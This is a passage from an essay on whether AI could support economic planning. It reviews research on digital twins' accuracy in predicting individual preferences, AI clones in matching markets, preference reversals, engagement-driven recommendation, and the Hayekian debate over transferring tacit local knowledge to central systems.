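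Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave these twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, and 1,784 took part. The twins answered the same questions. Across 164 outcomes, average accuracy was 74.8% for twins given a person's full record, 74.6% for twins given only 14 demographic facts, and 73.4% for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%, because a random answer on a graded scale is often close to the person's actual answer.

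This kind of accuracy doesn't show whether a twin can tell people apart, so Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between twins and people on each outcome. A correlation of 0 means the twins' answers are unrelated to how people differ from one another, and 1 means they track those differences perfectly. The average was 0.20 with full records and 0.15 with demographics. The extra 500 answers helped, but the twins' answers still reflected little of what set each person apart. The twins' estimates of the population's average weren't especially good either. Surveying about ten people would have given an estimate about as close.

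Ahn and colleagues reanalysed these two datasets and two others, and found that the twins did worse in all four than a baseline that gives everybody the average human answer to each question. In Twin-2K-500, the baseline reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, against 89.0% for the twins on the same calculation. So the twins, which had seemed to capture 2,000 individuals in detail, did slightly worse than a method that used no information specific to any of them.

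The researchers checked whether people's differences from the average were mostly noise, which might have explained the twins' failures. They used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. About 61% of the variation around the average was stable. Nearly all of this stable part was specific to the question, as when one person likes jazz and dislikes coriander, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. The twins captured about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

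Better models and more data did not solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues compared newer models, up to Gemini 3 Pro, and none beat GPT-4.1 in the mega-study. Extra training on human answers made the twins' answers in that study almost as varied as people's but made the twins worse at predicting which person would give which answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness when models inferred personality from people's writing. Many models had a low average error because their estimates stayed close to what is typical. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.

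Park and colleagues' twins did much better than this, beating the most common answer by over 13 percentage points. Their model was newer than any Ahn and colleagues tested, but the information the twins were given probably matters more. The best twins had each person's answers to other questions in the same survey, many on related attitudes. A standard statistical method with no knowledge of language did almost as well from those answers, at 72.6%, after training on other participants' answers to the target questions.

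The records in Twin-2K-500 were also more useful for some questions than others. The twins captured about a quarter of people's stable, question-specific differences on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. This is a reason to build twins from records on the same subject as the decision. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) does this for commercial questions, using existing data on employment, household equipment and how people spend their time.

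A voting delegate might therefore do fairly well on a familiar dispute about taxes, much as models predicted many of the Brazilian volunteers' choices. Relying on it for a new kind of proposal would be much riskier. Ahn and colleagues report that a model trained on 170 social science studies explained 7.6% of individual differences in those studies and only 0.7% in 40 new ones. Politics is also not easy to predict in general, since Peng and colleagues found below-average correlations on political outcomes.

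### What a planner could use

Planners can do without most of this individual detail. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a system that predicts groups' survey answers without interviewing anyone. It correctly predicted the direction in which groups differ 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a conventional statistical model. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real results, compared with 5.6% if the national result were used for every group. The system is useful, but most of its accuracy comes from the national result, which somebody has to collect.

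Even perfectly accurate averages of people's preferences can mislead a planner if they come from the wrong questions. MIT News reported in June 2026 that researchers had proved that rankings of three options can reveal whether people who like one thing also tend to like another, but choices between two options cannot.

Suppose a planner asks each person in two towns to choose between two of three spreads. In the first town, half the people rank butter first, margarine second and olive oil last, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. In the second town, all six possible orders are equally common. Both towns split evenly on every pair, so the planner can't tell them apart, however many people answer. But if a shop stocks all three spreads, nobody in the first town will buy margarine, while a third of the people in the second will.

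### Saying one would buy and paying

Predicted purchases come closest to the values that a planner or a delegate would need. Dejan's *From Free-Text to Likert Distributions* describes a method in which a model playing a shopper reacts to a product in words, and software converts those words to a rating of how likely the shopper is to buy. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's ratings about 90% as well as people reproduce their own. Buteau's *Synthetic consumers work better when they talk first* traces the work to a 2025 paper by Benjamin Maier and colleagues.

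These ratings are stated preferences and don't show the most that people would pay. They could still help a company choose between two shampoos, but they are poor evidence that a model could have estimated Ada's 10 or Cleo's 4. A planner who treated stated interest as demand might produce more than people would buy.

The results were worse when Park and colleagues tested decisions with real money at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions by twins with interviews and surveys were off by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The two-hour interviews had helped the model predict what people said about politics and family, but didn't help it predict what they did with money.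 The games don't directly test willingness to pay for a heater, because nobody was buying anything, but they do test whether a model can use a person's account of herself to predict choices that cost her money.

One cause was that the twins behaved too much like textbook rational agents, choosing the option that earned the most more often than people did. Peng and colleagues found a similar bias, in that their twins tended to answer factual questions correctly even when the person couldn't. Their twins also failed to show the *compromise effect*, in which people like a product more when it is the middle option. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that richer records improved twins' predictions of how people would rate marketing material, but that the twins reasoned more deliberately than the people they copied.

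A twin can also appear human because it was trained on the psychology literature. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong *default effect*, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. A planner who tested models only on well-known findings would trust them too much.

### Written tastes and long lists

An imperfect prediction may still be better than what people can report themselves, particularly when they have to rank a long list, as in deferred acceptance.

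Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 online workers to write a short description of the paid tasks they liked and disliked, as if for a friend who would choose tasks for them. The workers then ranked 50 tasks that differed in pay, length and type of work. Most workers sorted their favourites and left many of the other tasks in the random order they appeared in. MBA students did the same with 31 projects, even though the ranking determined their coursework for a semester.

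A language model used each description to estimate how much the worker would value every task. The researchers then simulated markets of 50 workers and assigned the tasks in several ways:

- Workers took turns in a random order, and each received the best remaining task on their own ranked list.
- Workers received equal budgets of pretend money to spend on chances of getting each task, with the model's estimates deciding how they spent it.
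- Each worker applied for a single task and risked losing it to someone else.

Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose among the tasks each method would have given them, without knowing which method was which. They tended to prefer the results of the single application when few people wanted the same tasks, and leaned towards those of the other two methods when many did. The descriptions evidently contained useful information about what people wanted, but the experiment does not show that the descriptions were better than rankings, because the methods also differed in how they assigned the tasks.

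In a newer experiment by the same three economists, people again described the jobs they wanted, but had to rank anywhere from 10 to 100 options. According to Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, people's effort stopped rising as the list grew, and their choices became less stable. Estimates based on the written descriptions worsened much less.

The likely reason is that a ranking takes more work with every added option. Even the most efficient sorting method can need 22 comparisons for 10 options, and more than 500 for 100. A model can apply a description to any number of options. Rusak and colleagues give the example of someone who loves crisp, tart fruit and avoids fruit with pits. From this, a model can place an apple above a cherry. If the shop starts selling dates next week, the model can place them below the cherry, because they have pits and aren't tart, without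 the person having to do anything.

This works only if people can describe most of what matters to them in a paragraph. The 50 tasks differed in three main ways, all easy to name, but people choosing a flatmate or a spouse may care about many more things, including some they couldn't describe.

### Two meetings against unlimited clones

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models a person's search for a match. People are points in a ball of radius 1, with the searcher at the centre and everyone else spread evenly through it. Each dimension is a personal attribute, such as punctuality or style of humour, and the best match is the person closest to the searcher. The searcher learns the true distance to anyone they meet. An AI platform represents each person, including the searcher, by a clone with a random error on every attribute, and picks the person whose clone is closest to the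 searcher's.

With one attribute, the closest of *m* people met in person is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away from the searcher. That distance is a half after one meeting and a third after two, and it approaches zero as the number of meetings grows. The platform's average distance stays above zero even with infinitely many candidates. It can find a clone identical to the searcher's, but part of the resemblance will come from errors in the clones. Some finite number of meetings must therefore produce a closer match on average than the platform can.

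Liang proves that with enough attributes, this number is only two. Errors on many attributes add up until they outweigh the real differences between people, and the platform's choice becomes hardly better than a random one. Meeting two people and keeping the closer also becomes less valuable, because in a ball with many dimensions nearly everybody is close to the edge, but its advantage over a random choice shrinks more slowly than the platform's. With 100 attributes, a random person is on average 0.990 away and the closer of two people is 0.985 away. The result therefore reflects the clones' poor performance more than the value of the meetings.

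The number of attributes at which two meetings overtake unlimited search depends on the clones' accuracy. With a typical error of 0.1 on each attribute, it is about 145. The ball stays the same size as attributes are added, so by then people typically differ from the searcher by only about 0.08 on each one, which is less than the clones' typical error. If the clones' errors stayed well below the real differences, a large enough platform would do better than two meetings, however many attributes there were.

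A clone at the break-even point would have a correlation of about 0.63 with the real person on each attribute. Peng and colleagues' twins reached only 0.20, while Park and colleagues' best twins reached 0.64 on graded survey questions. The comparison is rough, since survey answers are not the same as personality and twins make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. But it suggests Liang's pessimistic case is realistic for some current twins.

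Other assumptions favour meeting in person. A first date rarely reveals exactly how compatible two people are, and people don't always want a partner like themselves. Liang also compares meetings with leaving the decision entirely to clones. A marketplace could instead use clones to shortlist ten people for the searcher to meet, which seems a much better use of an imperfect model than letting it make the final choice.

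### People whom models know less well

The errors are harder to accept because they don't affect everyone equally. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If an agency used such predictions to distribute heaters, it would be most likely to misjudge the people who most needed one.

Better records can reduce differences in accuracy between groups. When Park and colleagues' AI had only demographics, its accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. With interviews and surveys, the gap was 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently these groups repeated their own answers. The gap between income groups also shrank, from 3.7 points to 2.6, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. All the interviews were in English,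 and the researchers paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. People who speak another language, or won't spend two hours answering an AI's questions, might not get the same benefit.

In a marketplace, a poor model of a person can also make her harder to find. Liang extends the theory to two groups that are identical except that the platform has more data on one of them. A searcher is more likely to be matched with someone from the group with more data, and with enough attributes this becomes almost certain. A person who kept her messages private could therefore be the best match for someone and still rarely appear in the results.

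## Whether people's wants exist before they choose

Experiments with simple bets show that people often express different wants when researchers ask in different ways. But tests of digital twins assume that each person has a settled want and would express the same one however they were asked.

### Two bets and two answers

Suppose a safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while a risky bet has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people take the safe bet when experimenters ask them to choose between bets like these, but many of the same people put a higher price on the risky one when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

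The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) reported these *preference reversals* in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. A likely reason is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk of losing.

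The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) suspected that the effect would disappear once participants had a reason to think carefully. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, they let some participants play for real money and used a selling procedure in which participants did best by stating their true price. With money at stake, people who had chosen the safe bet still priced the risky one higher 70% of the time, compared with 56% when nothing was at stake.

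Suppose a woman chooses a safe bet over a risky one, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the risky one at $6. A delegate that had learned only from her prices would get her the risky bet, even though she would choose the safe one. More prices would make the delegate more confident but wouldn't correct it. Dividing its score by her consistency wouldn't reveal the problem either, because she might give the same two prices every time.

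Most wants are more stable than a preference between the two bets, which are almost equally good. Cleo, for example, wants a warmer flat however anyone asks her. But close decisions matter to a planner, because the people who are nearly indifferent determine how much demand changes when a price changes.

### A want that followed the product

Sony's Walkman, a portable cassette player that went on sale in Japan in July 1979, is a popular example of a want that didn't exist until the product did. According to Cosmos Institute, Sony's surveys consistently suggested no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway. Sound & Vision's *Flashback 1979* recounts that Sony needed to sell 30,000 for the product to make economic sense, although none of its tape decks had sold more than 15,000. Sony sold all of the first 30,000.

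The story shows that surveys can miss a product people will buy. It is weaker evidence that no data could have revealed the want. Cosmos Institute also reports that Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars, so he was himself inferring a want from behaviour. A preference model with the same observations might have suggested a smaller player. (The Los Angeles Times' *Ubiquitous Walkman Celebrates First Decade* has a different story, in which Morita wanted to stop his children's stereos from deafening him.)

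Sales alone can't show whether the Walkman met a want people already had or Sony's marketing created one. Mental Floss' *Recorded History* reports that Sony sold only 3,000 in the first month and then decided to market the player aggressively. People retell the story because Morita was right, so finding out whether executives should generally ignore surveys would also require counting the products that failed after surveys rejected them.

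### When behaviour hides a want

People may also have a settled want that their behaviour hides. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will take it away.

Their model of an online platform gives each user two selves. The reflective self wants to see a limited number of posts or videos. The impulsive self sometimes moves on to the next item before the reflective self can stop. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform and correctly anticipates what will happen there. Only the reflective self's satisfaction counts as the user's benefit.

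While the reflective self remains interested, each item is worth *v* to it, and the time would be worth *W* elsewhere. Its interest survives each item with probability *q*, and so lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Each item also has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self. This adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items that the user gets nothing from, while still losing *W* on each. Her average net benefit from a visit is therefore

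(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If this is negative, she stays away. Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Average items seen | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its content harder to resist, the user spends more time on it and gains less from it. Her visits are longest just before she quits, when she gains nothing from them.

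A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish this from a real improvement. She would also see 14 items if better content kept her reflective self interested that long and nothing hooked her impulsive self, but her benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The platform in the model is trying to make users happy, but it assumes that they want whatever they keep watching. A delegate working only for the user would make the same mistake if it learned only from her viewing.

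Kleinberg and colleagues accept that some impulsive appeal is harmless. If more gripping items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. But their model assumes that people's reflective preferences are the right measure of what benefits them. That is more convincing for potato chips than for an evening of comedy that a man enjoys but thinks he should have spent working.

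People who run engagement-based platforms could answer that their algorithms simply reflect what users like. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes this as a common criticism of automated audits. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this claim with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all these tweets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see more like them.

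Users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and its political tweets were more hostile to the other side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, engagement was evidently a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

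Following people's stated wants causes its own problems. When the researchers selected the tweets each user said they valued most, those tweets were less angry and less partisan. But hostility fell mainly because fewer tweets attacked the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers got a better result by choosing the less hostile tweet when a user rated tweets equally. That may well be a good rule, but it came from the researchers' judgement, not from a preference they had found in the users. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, however, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

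### Predictions that make themselves true

A system that infers wants often decides what people see next, and then learns from how they respond. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays whatever her music app recommends. By chance, her first ten songs are six jazz and four folk. From then on, the app recommends whichever she has played more. After 100 songs, she has played 96 jazz and 4 folk. Every prediction has come true and the data strongly suggest that she prefers jazz, but she still likes both equally.

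Similarly, a planner that predicts no demand for ceramic heating panels, and so makes none, will never have sales data that could prove it wrong. Trial batches of panels, or a few songs picked at random, could expose such errors. Trials are less useful if hearing 90 jazz songs has made the listener love jazz, because the app has then changed the want it was supposed to measure and will pass any test of accuracy.

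Never updating the system isn't a good solution. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that standard training on people's preferences gives a model a fixed snapshot of those preferences, while its users and the world keep changing. New data would keep the model current, but would also reflect its own earlier recommendations.

Experiments show that displayed popularity and ratings can influence what people choose and how much they will pay. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran an online music market with 12,207 participants and reversed the songs' popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, so false information could not make people want just anything. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Online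 Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, found that randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for songs. This is a problem for a planner who wants to use willingness to pay as evidence of an independent want.

There is much less evidence of lasting change. In the Twitter study, the political tweets selected by the algorithm made people feel worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations, but people reported these feelings only right after reading each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political polarisation over up to three months. They also cite research showing that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through YouTube's algorithm.

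These findings count against the idea that algorithms can easily remake people's politics, but they don't rule out slower effects. An algorithm that rewards angry posts may lead everyone to write more of them, and people without the algorithm will see those posts too. The algorithm also influences which accounts people follow, and therefore which recent tweets the Twitter study used for comparison. None of these political studies measured whether years of recommendations change which goods people want.

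### Arguing over wants instead of measuring them

Some socialists think that an economy should give people a way to argue about their wants, and that better measurement can't replace that argument. Benanav's *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (2025) has the most detailed design, a *multi-criterial economy* based on Neurath's objection to measuring welfare in a single unit.

Suppose a town can afford one of three housing plans. One provides 100 flats and two parks, another 80 flats and five parks, and the third 70 flats and four parks. The town can reject the third plan, because the second provides more of both. To rank the other two, it needs to know how many flats a park is worth. A preference model could estimate that number for each resident. But if Benanav is right, residents may not have a fixed number to estimate, and will work out what matters to them partly by arguing over the plans.

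His economy would keep consumer markets. People would spend *credits* on goods, firms would trade with one another in *points*, and nobody could convert one into the other. Boards with elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider community, together with technical experts, would choose which new investments to fund. Firms could not pay for new investment with their surplus points. A public database called the Data Matrix would help people forecast the effects of each proposal but would not make the decision, so preference models could inform this system without running it.

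The technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects, in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, that people form their values while using a technology, so they can't decide from a stable position what it should be for. Nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life, and people are working out what it means for teaching, authorship and intimacy as they use them. Morozov would support many experiments with AI, run by cities, cooperatives and political movements. A city might put its own models in schools and clinics under rules set by residents, who could later change or abandon them.

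Benanav replies in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that having a child or moving abroad also changes what a person values, but people still have to decide whether to do these things. His boards would choose between rival projects rather than abstract values, and society would revise its priorities as it saw the results. He adds that experiments cost money. If a school district's AI system cost 20 to 30 million of the 100 million points in an annual education budget, other projects would have to wait. He argues that Morozov never explains who would choose between them.

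Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, answers that Benanav's boards would mostly reveal values people had formed elsewhere, much as economists think purchases reveal existing preferences. He quotes the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who argued in 1991 that even an all-knowing, benevolent planner "cannot create that which is not there". Their argument goes further than Hayek's account of competition as discovery, because people can't discover a want that nobody has yet imagined.

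Morozov had sketched an alternative in a 2019 essay, *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*. Software would match people who have a problem with people who can solve it, outside the market, and they would share the solutions freely. He calls this "solidarity as a discovery procedure" and argues that people may learn as much about their needs from being parents, students or citizens as from shopping. He also praises a scheme by the economist Daniel Saros, in which consumers register what they expect to need before each production period and earn a larger bonus if they buy what they predicted. The scheme would help producers plan, but the bonus would also discourage people from changing their minds.

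Morozov is persuasive about how wants form, but Benanav is right that somebody must still allocate the money. An Investment Board could set aside part of its budget for experiments whose purpose nobody can yet explain. This would partly answer Morozov's objection, though he would probably still dislike requiring people to apply to a board.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related case about how AI systems themselves should behave. They reject three common assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should therefore follow the preferences of one or more people. They argue that each system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated.

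In their view, preferences are evidence of people's values and reasons but can't replace them. When a company pays people to compare two chatbot answers, they mostly judge which is the better answer of its kind rather than report what they personally want. Similarly, an AI adviser to the valley's council might have to explain the waterworks fairly to both sides, even if most residents would enjoy a one-sided account. The adviser then has a standard that doesn't change whenever its audience's wishes do. But the residents still have to agree on that standard, and those who want different things from the council may also want different things from its adviser.

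### Markets and elections shape wants too

Advocates of inferred preferences can reply that prices and votes don't measure fixed wants either. Companies advertise and political parties campaign to change what people want before they buy or vote. Even Cosmos Institute, which defends markets, says that taking part in exchange changes people's preferences. Discussion changes them too, as when people using the Habermas Machine moved closer together in their views.

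Markets may produce some of the consistency that economists assume people already have. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded repeatedly with people who chose one option but put a higher price on another, taking a little money from them each time. These reversals soon became rare, so a model of these people's preferences made before the trading would have been out of date afterward.

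Influencing people's wants is therefore not enough to rule out an AI system. It matters more whether anyone can compete with that influence or undo it. A company that persuades people to want its heaters still has to sell them against rival heaters, and a governing party has opponents who campaign too. A planner that recommended goods, inferred the demand for them and decided what to produce would have no rival unless people could buy elsewhere or vote it out. A private platform with few competitors could have nearly as much freedom to shape the wants it claims to serve.

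## Whether practical knowledge can be moved to a central system

A planner that knew exactly what people wanted would still need to know how to make it. The people who run kilns, kitchens and delivery routes have much of that knowledge, and Hayek thought a central plan would miss most of it.

In 1945 Hayek called practical knowledge the knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* quotes his examples, including an estate agent who knows almost only about temporary opportunities. Statistics leave this knowledge out because they add together items whose differences may matter for a particular decision. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2010), Hayek concluded that a planner working from statistics would have to find some way to leave decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

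Polanyi's best-known example of tacit knowledge is recognising a face, which nearly everyone can do without being able to explain how. Hungarian Conservative's *Michael Polanyi's Fundamental Criticism of Central Planning* contrasts this with explicit knowledge, such as the fact that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, and argues that better computers would not solve the problem tacit knowledge poses for planners.

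### Unwritten, short-lived and private knowledge

The woman who operates the kiln at the tile factory can tell from the look of a glaze that a batch will crack, but she can't explain how she knows. She knows the kiln will be free tonight because a customer has just cancelled. She also knows she could fire a fifth more tiles than she reports, but she keeps quiet because a planner would raise her target.

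A planner could learn to recognise bad glazes by filming thousands of firings and training a model on the results. That would not help with a cancellation tonight, which the planner needs to hear about within hours for the news to be useful. Neither cameras nor a fast connection would make a potter reveal her spare capacity, since she has a reason to hide it. She may also object to the cameras if she expects the model to replace her.

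AI has weakened Polanyi's argument most. Software can learn to recognise particular people from photographs without anyone listing the features that identify them. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe this kind of knowledge as codifiable to machines but not to humans. A firm can run as many copies of the model as its computers allow, whereas an expert can work only a limited number of hours. So it may be possible to copy knowledge that nobody can put into words, although a planner who relied on the copy could not read it to check what the model had learned.

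### Who should own the cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, examine what would happen to firms if AI made local knowledge transferable. In one example, they model a café chain as two local managers and a headquarters. The contracts between them are *incomplete*, meaning they can't cover every situation or specify how much effort a manager should put into learning her neighbourhood's tastes. Ownership of the cafés therefore matters, because the owner decides whatever the contracts leave open.

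The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort without compensation from the others, and afterwards they divide what the cafés earn. A manager who owns her café and its ovens can carry on alone if talks with headquarters fail, so she can insist on a larger share. That gives her a stronger reason to invest beforehand.

In the model, each party earns its *Shapley value*, the average of what it would add across every possible order in which the parties could join. Because the managers can't team up without headquarters, what a manager's extra effort adds gets a weight of 1/3 when all three work together, 1/6 when she works only with headquarters, and 1/2 when she works alone. Ownership doesn't affect what all three can do together, so only the other two amounts matter for the comparison.

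Let 1 be the value her extra effort adds when she and headquarters have only her café to work with. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is how many times more it adds when headquarters controls both cafés. *Local autonomy*, α, is the fraction of the 1 that she could obtain by herself in a café she owned. Leaving out the part that doesn't change, her incentive to invest is

- 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café, and
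- λ/6 if headquarters owns both.

Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. When α is 0.2, this threshold is 1.6 and her incentive as an owner is 0.267. If λ is 1.8, her incentive under headquarters is 0.300, so she works harder than she would as an owner. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés. When λ is above 1.6, everyone therefore invests more under central ownership, so it always produces a larger surplus.

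This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a multiplier of 1.5, the manager's incentive under central ownership is only 0.250, so she invests less than she would as an owner. But headquarters invests more, and its extra investment may be worth more than the reduction in hers.

In Hayek's case, by contrast, the managers' knowledge can't be transferred. The model assumes that a café is useless without the knowledge of how to run it. When headquarters works with only one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, because the other manager's knowledge is missing. That part of the calculation therefore no longer includes a gain from coordination, and the manager's incentive under central ownership falls to 1/6 (0.167), compared with 0.267 if she owns her café. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is better. Once AI lets headquarters own the knowledge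 along with the cafés, the threshold of 1.6 applies again.

Headquarters may also have more information than it can handle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to many similar cafés, of which headquarters can manage only some. With 100 cafés and an autonomy of 0.2, central ownership is sure to do better when the multiplier is above about 1.2 if headquarters can manage all of the cafés, or above 2.4 if it can manage only half. AI that helps headquarters process more information lowers this threshold.

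All of this concerns ownership within a firm. The chain could still buy its coffee and ovens at market prices and lose customers to better cafés. The model doesn't explain how a planner would know what an oven was worth to a bakery, which was Mises's question. It gives a reason to expect larger firms, but not to think an economy could do without markets.

### Knowledge can move outwards too

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published comment on the paper, accepts that AI could centralise decisions but argues that it could also decentralise them. A restaurant chain's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects powerful AI to spread quickly,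 noting that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

In the café model, this would mean greater local autonomy. If AI raised a manager's autonomy from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge could move outwards, but think central control will still be more attractive where local businesses depend heavily on one another. Whether they are right depends on how much AI increases each of the two numbers, which nobody has measured.

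Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms. By the same logic, he writes, decentralisation within firms could signal "a new era of entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who thinks the success of small firms using AI refutes planning.

### Copying the best support workers

The best evidence that AI can capture tacit skill comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 workers who answered small businesses' software questions by online chat. An AI system suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. It was built on GPT-3 and trained on past conversations and their outcomes, with extra weight on those of the top performers.

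Workers with the system resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not resolve significantly more, and the quality of their work fell slightly. New workers with AI did as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six. Managers had some choice over who got the system first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

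The less skilled workers also began to write more like the highly skilled ones. When technical faults cut off the AI's suggestions, they still handled chats faster than before they had the AI, so they had evidently kept some of this skill. The gains during outages grew with months of exposure to the AI and appeared mainly among workers who had followed its suggestions closely. These estimates are imprecise because there were few outages.

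This is good evidence that software can pass on skills that experts never wrote down. But support work is an unusually easy case, because it is done almost entirely in text that the company already records, and the company can tell whether each problem was solved. The kiln operator's work leaves a much poorer record. Even in the support chats, the system offered no suggestions when it had too little data on a topic.

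The company also gathered the knowledge centrally but left the decisions to workers, who followed only 38% of the suggestions on average and remained responsible for every conversation. The result supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's claim that AI can transfer know-how, but it also fits Goldfarb's expectation that ordinary workers would receive it.

### Shops that follow instructions from headquarters

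Some companies centralised local decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer traffic. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987, Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Store data can keep up with fast-changing sales, but they are less useful for anything that hasn't yet affected sales, such as tomorrow's street closure.

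Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures showing that American retailing has become more concentrated. The four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Other studies they cite find that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

These trends are consistent with their model but don't test it well. Most of the evidence predates modern AI, and, as Hurwicz warned, firms can grow without coordinating any better. A large company can also leave many decisions to its branches. A better test would compare who makes decisions in similar firms before and after they adopt AI, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest for future research.

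### Keeping AI close to the work

In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines published one of the strongest recent arguments against gathering knowledge at the centre. Its statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". A chef creating a recipe keeps learning from the results, so a record of what she knew last month is already incomplete. The company concludes that AI should be as widely distributed as the knowledge it uses, with organisations training their own models and continuing to adapt them.

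It accepts that AI can improve without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and easy to state and nobody holds hidden information about the rules. Neither condition holds in a kitchen. The company cites Toyota as an example of people and machines improving together. In 2014, Toyota brought expert craftsmen back to its production line to develop the knowledge needed to teach the machines.

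Thinking Machines openly says that it benefits when customers build on what makes them distinctive. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat larger rivals on benchmarks. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to dismiss it.

The argument is convincing for knowledge that keeps changing, but less so for tacit knowledge in general, since the support company copied some of its best workers' skill. Models owned by each organisation could also centralise control within it. A restaurant chain that trained a model on its chefs' work would be independent of the big AI companies, but its chefs might end up following the model's recipes.

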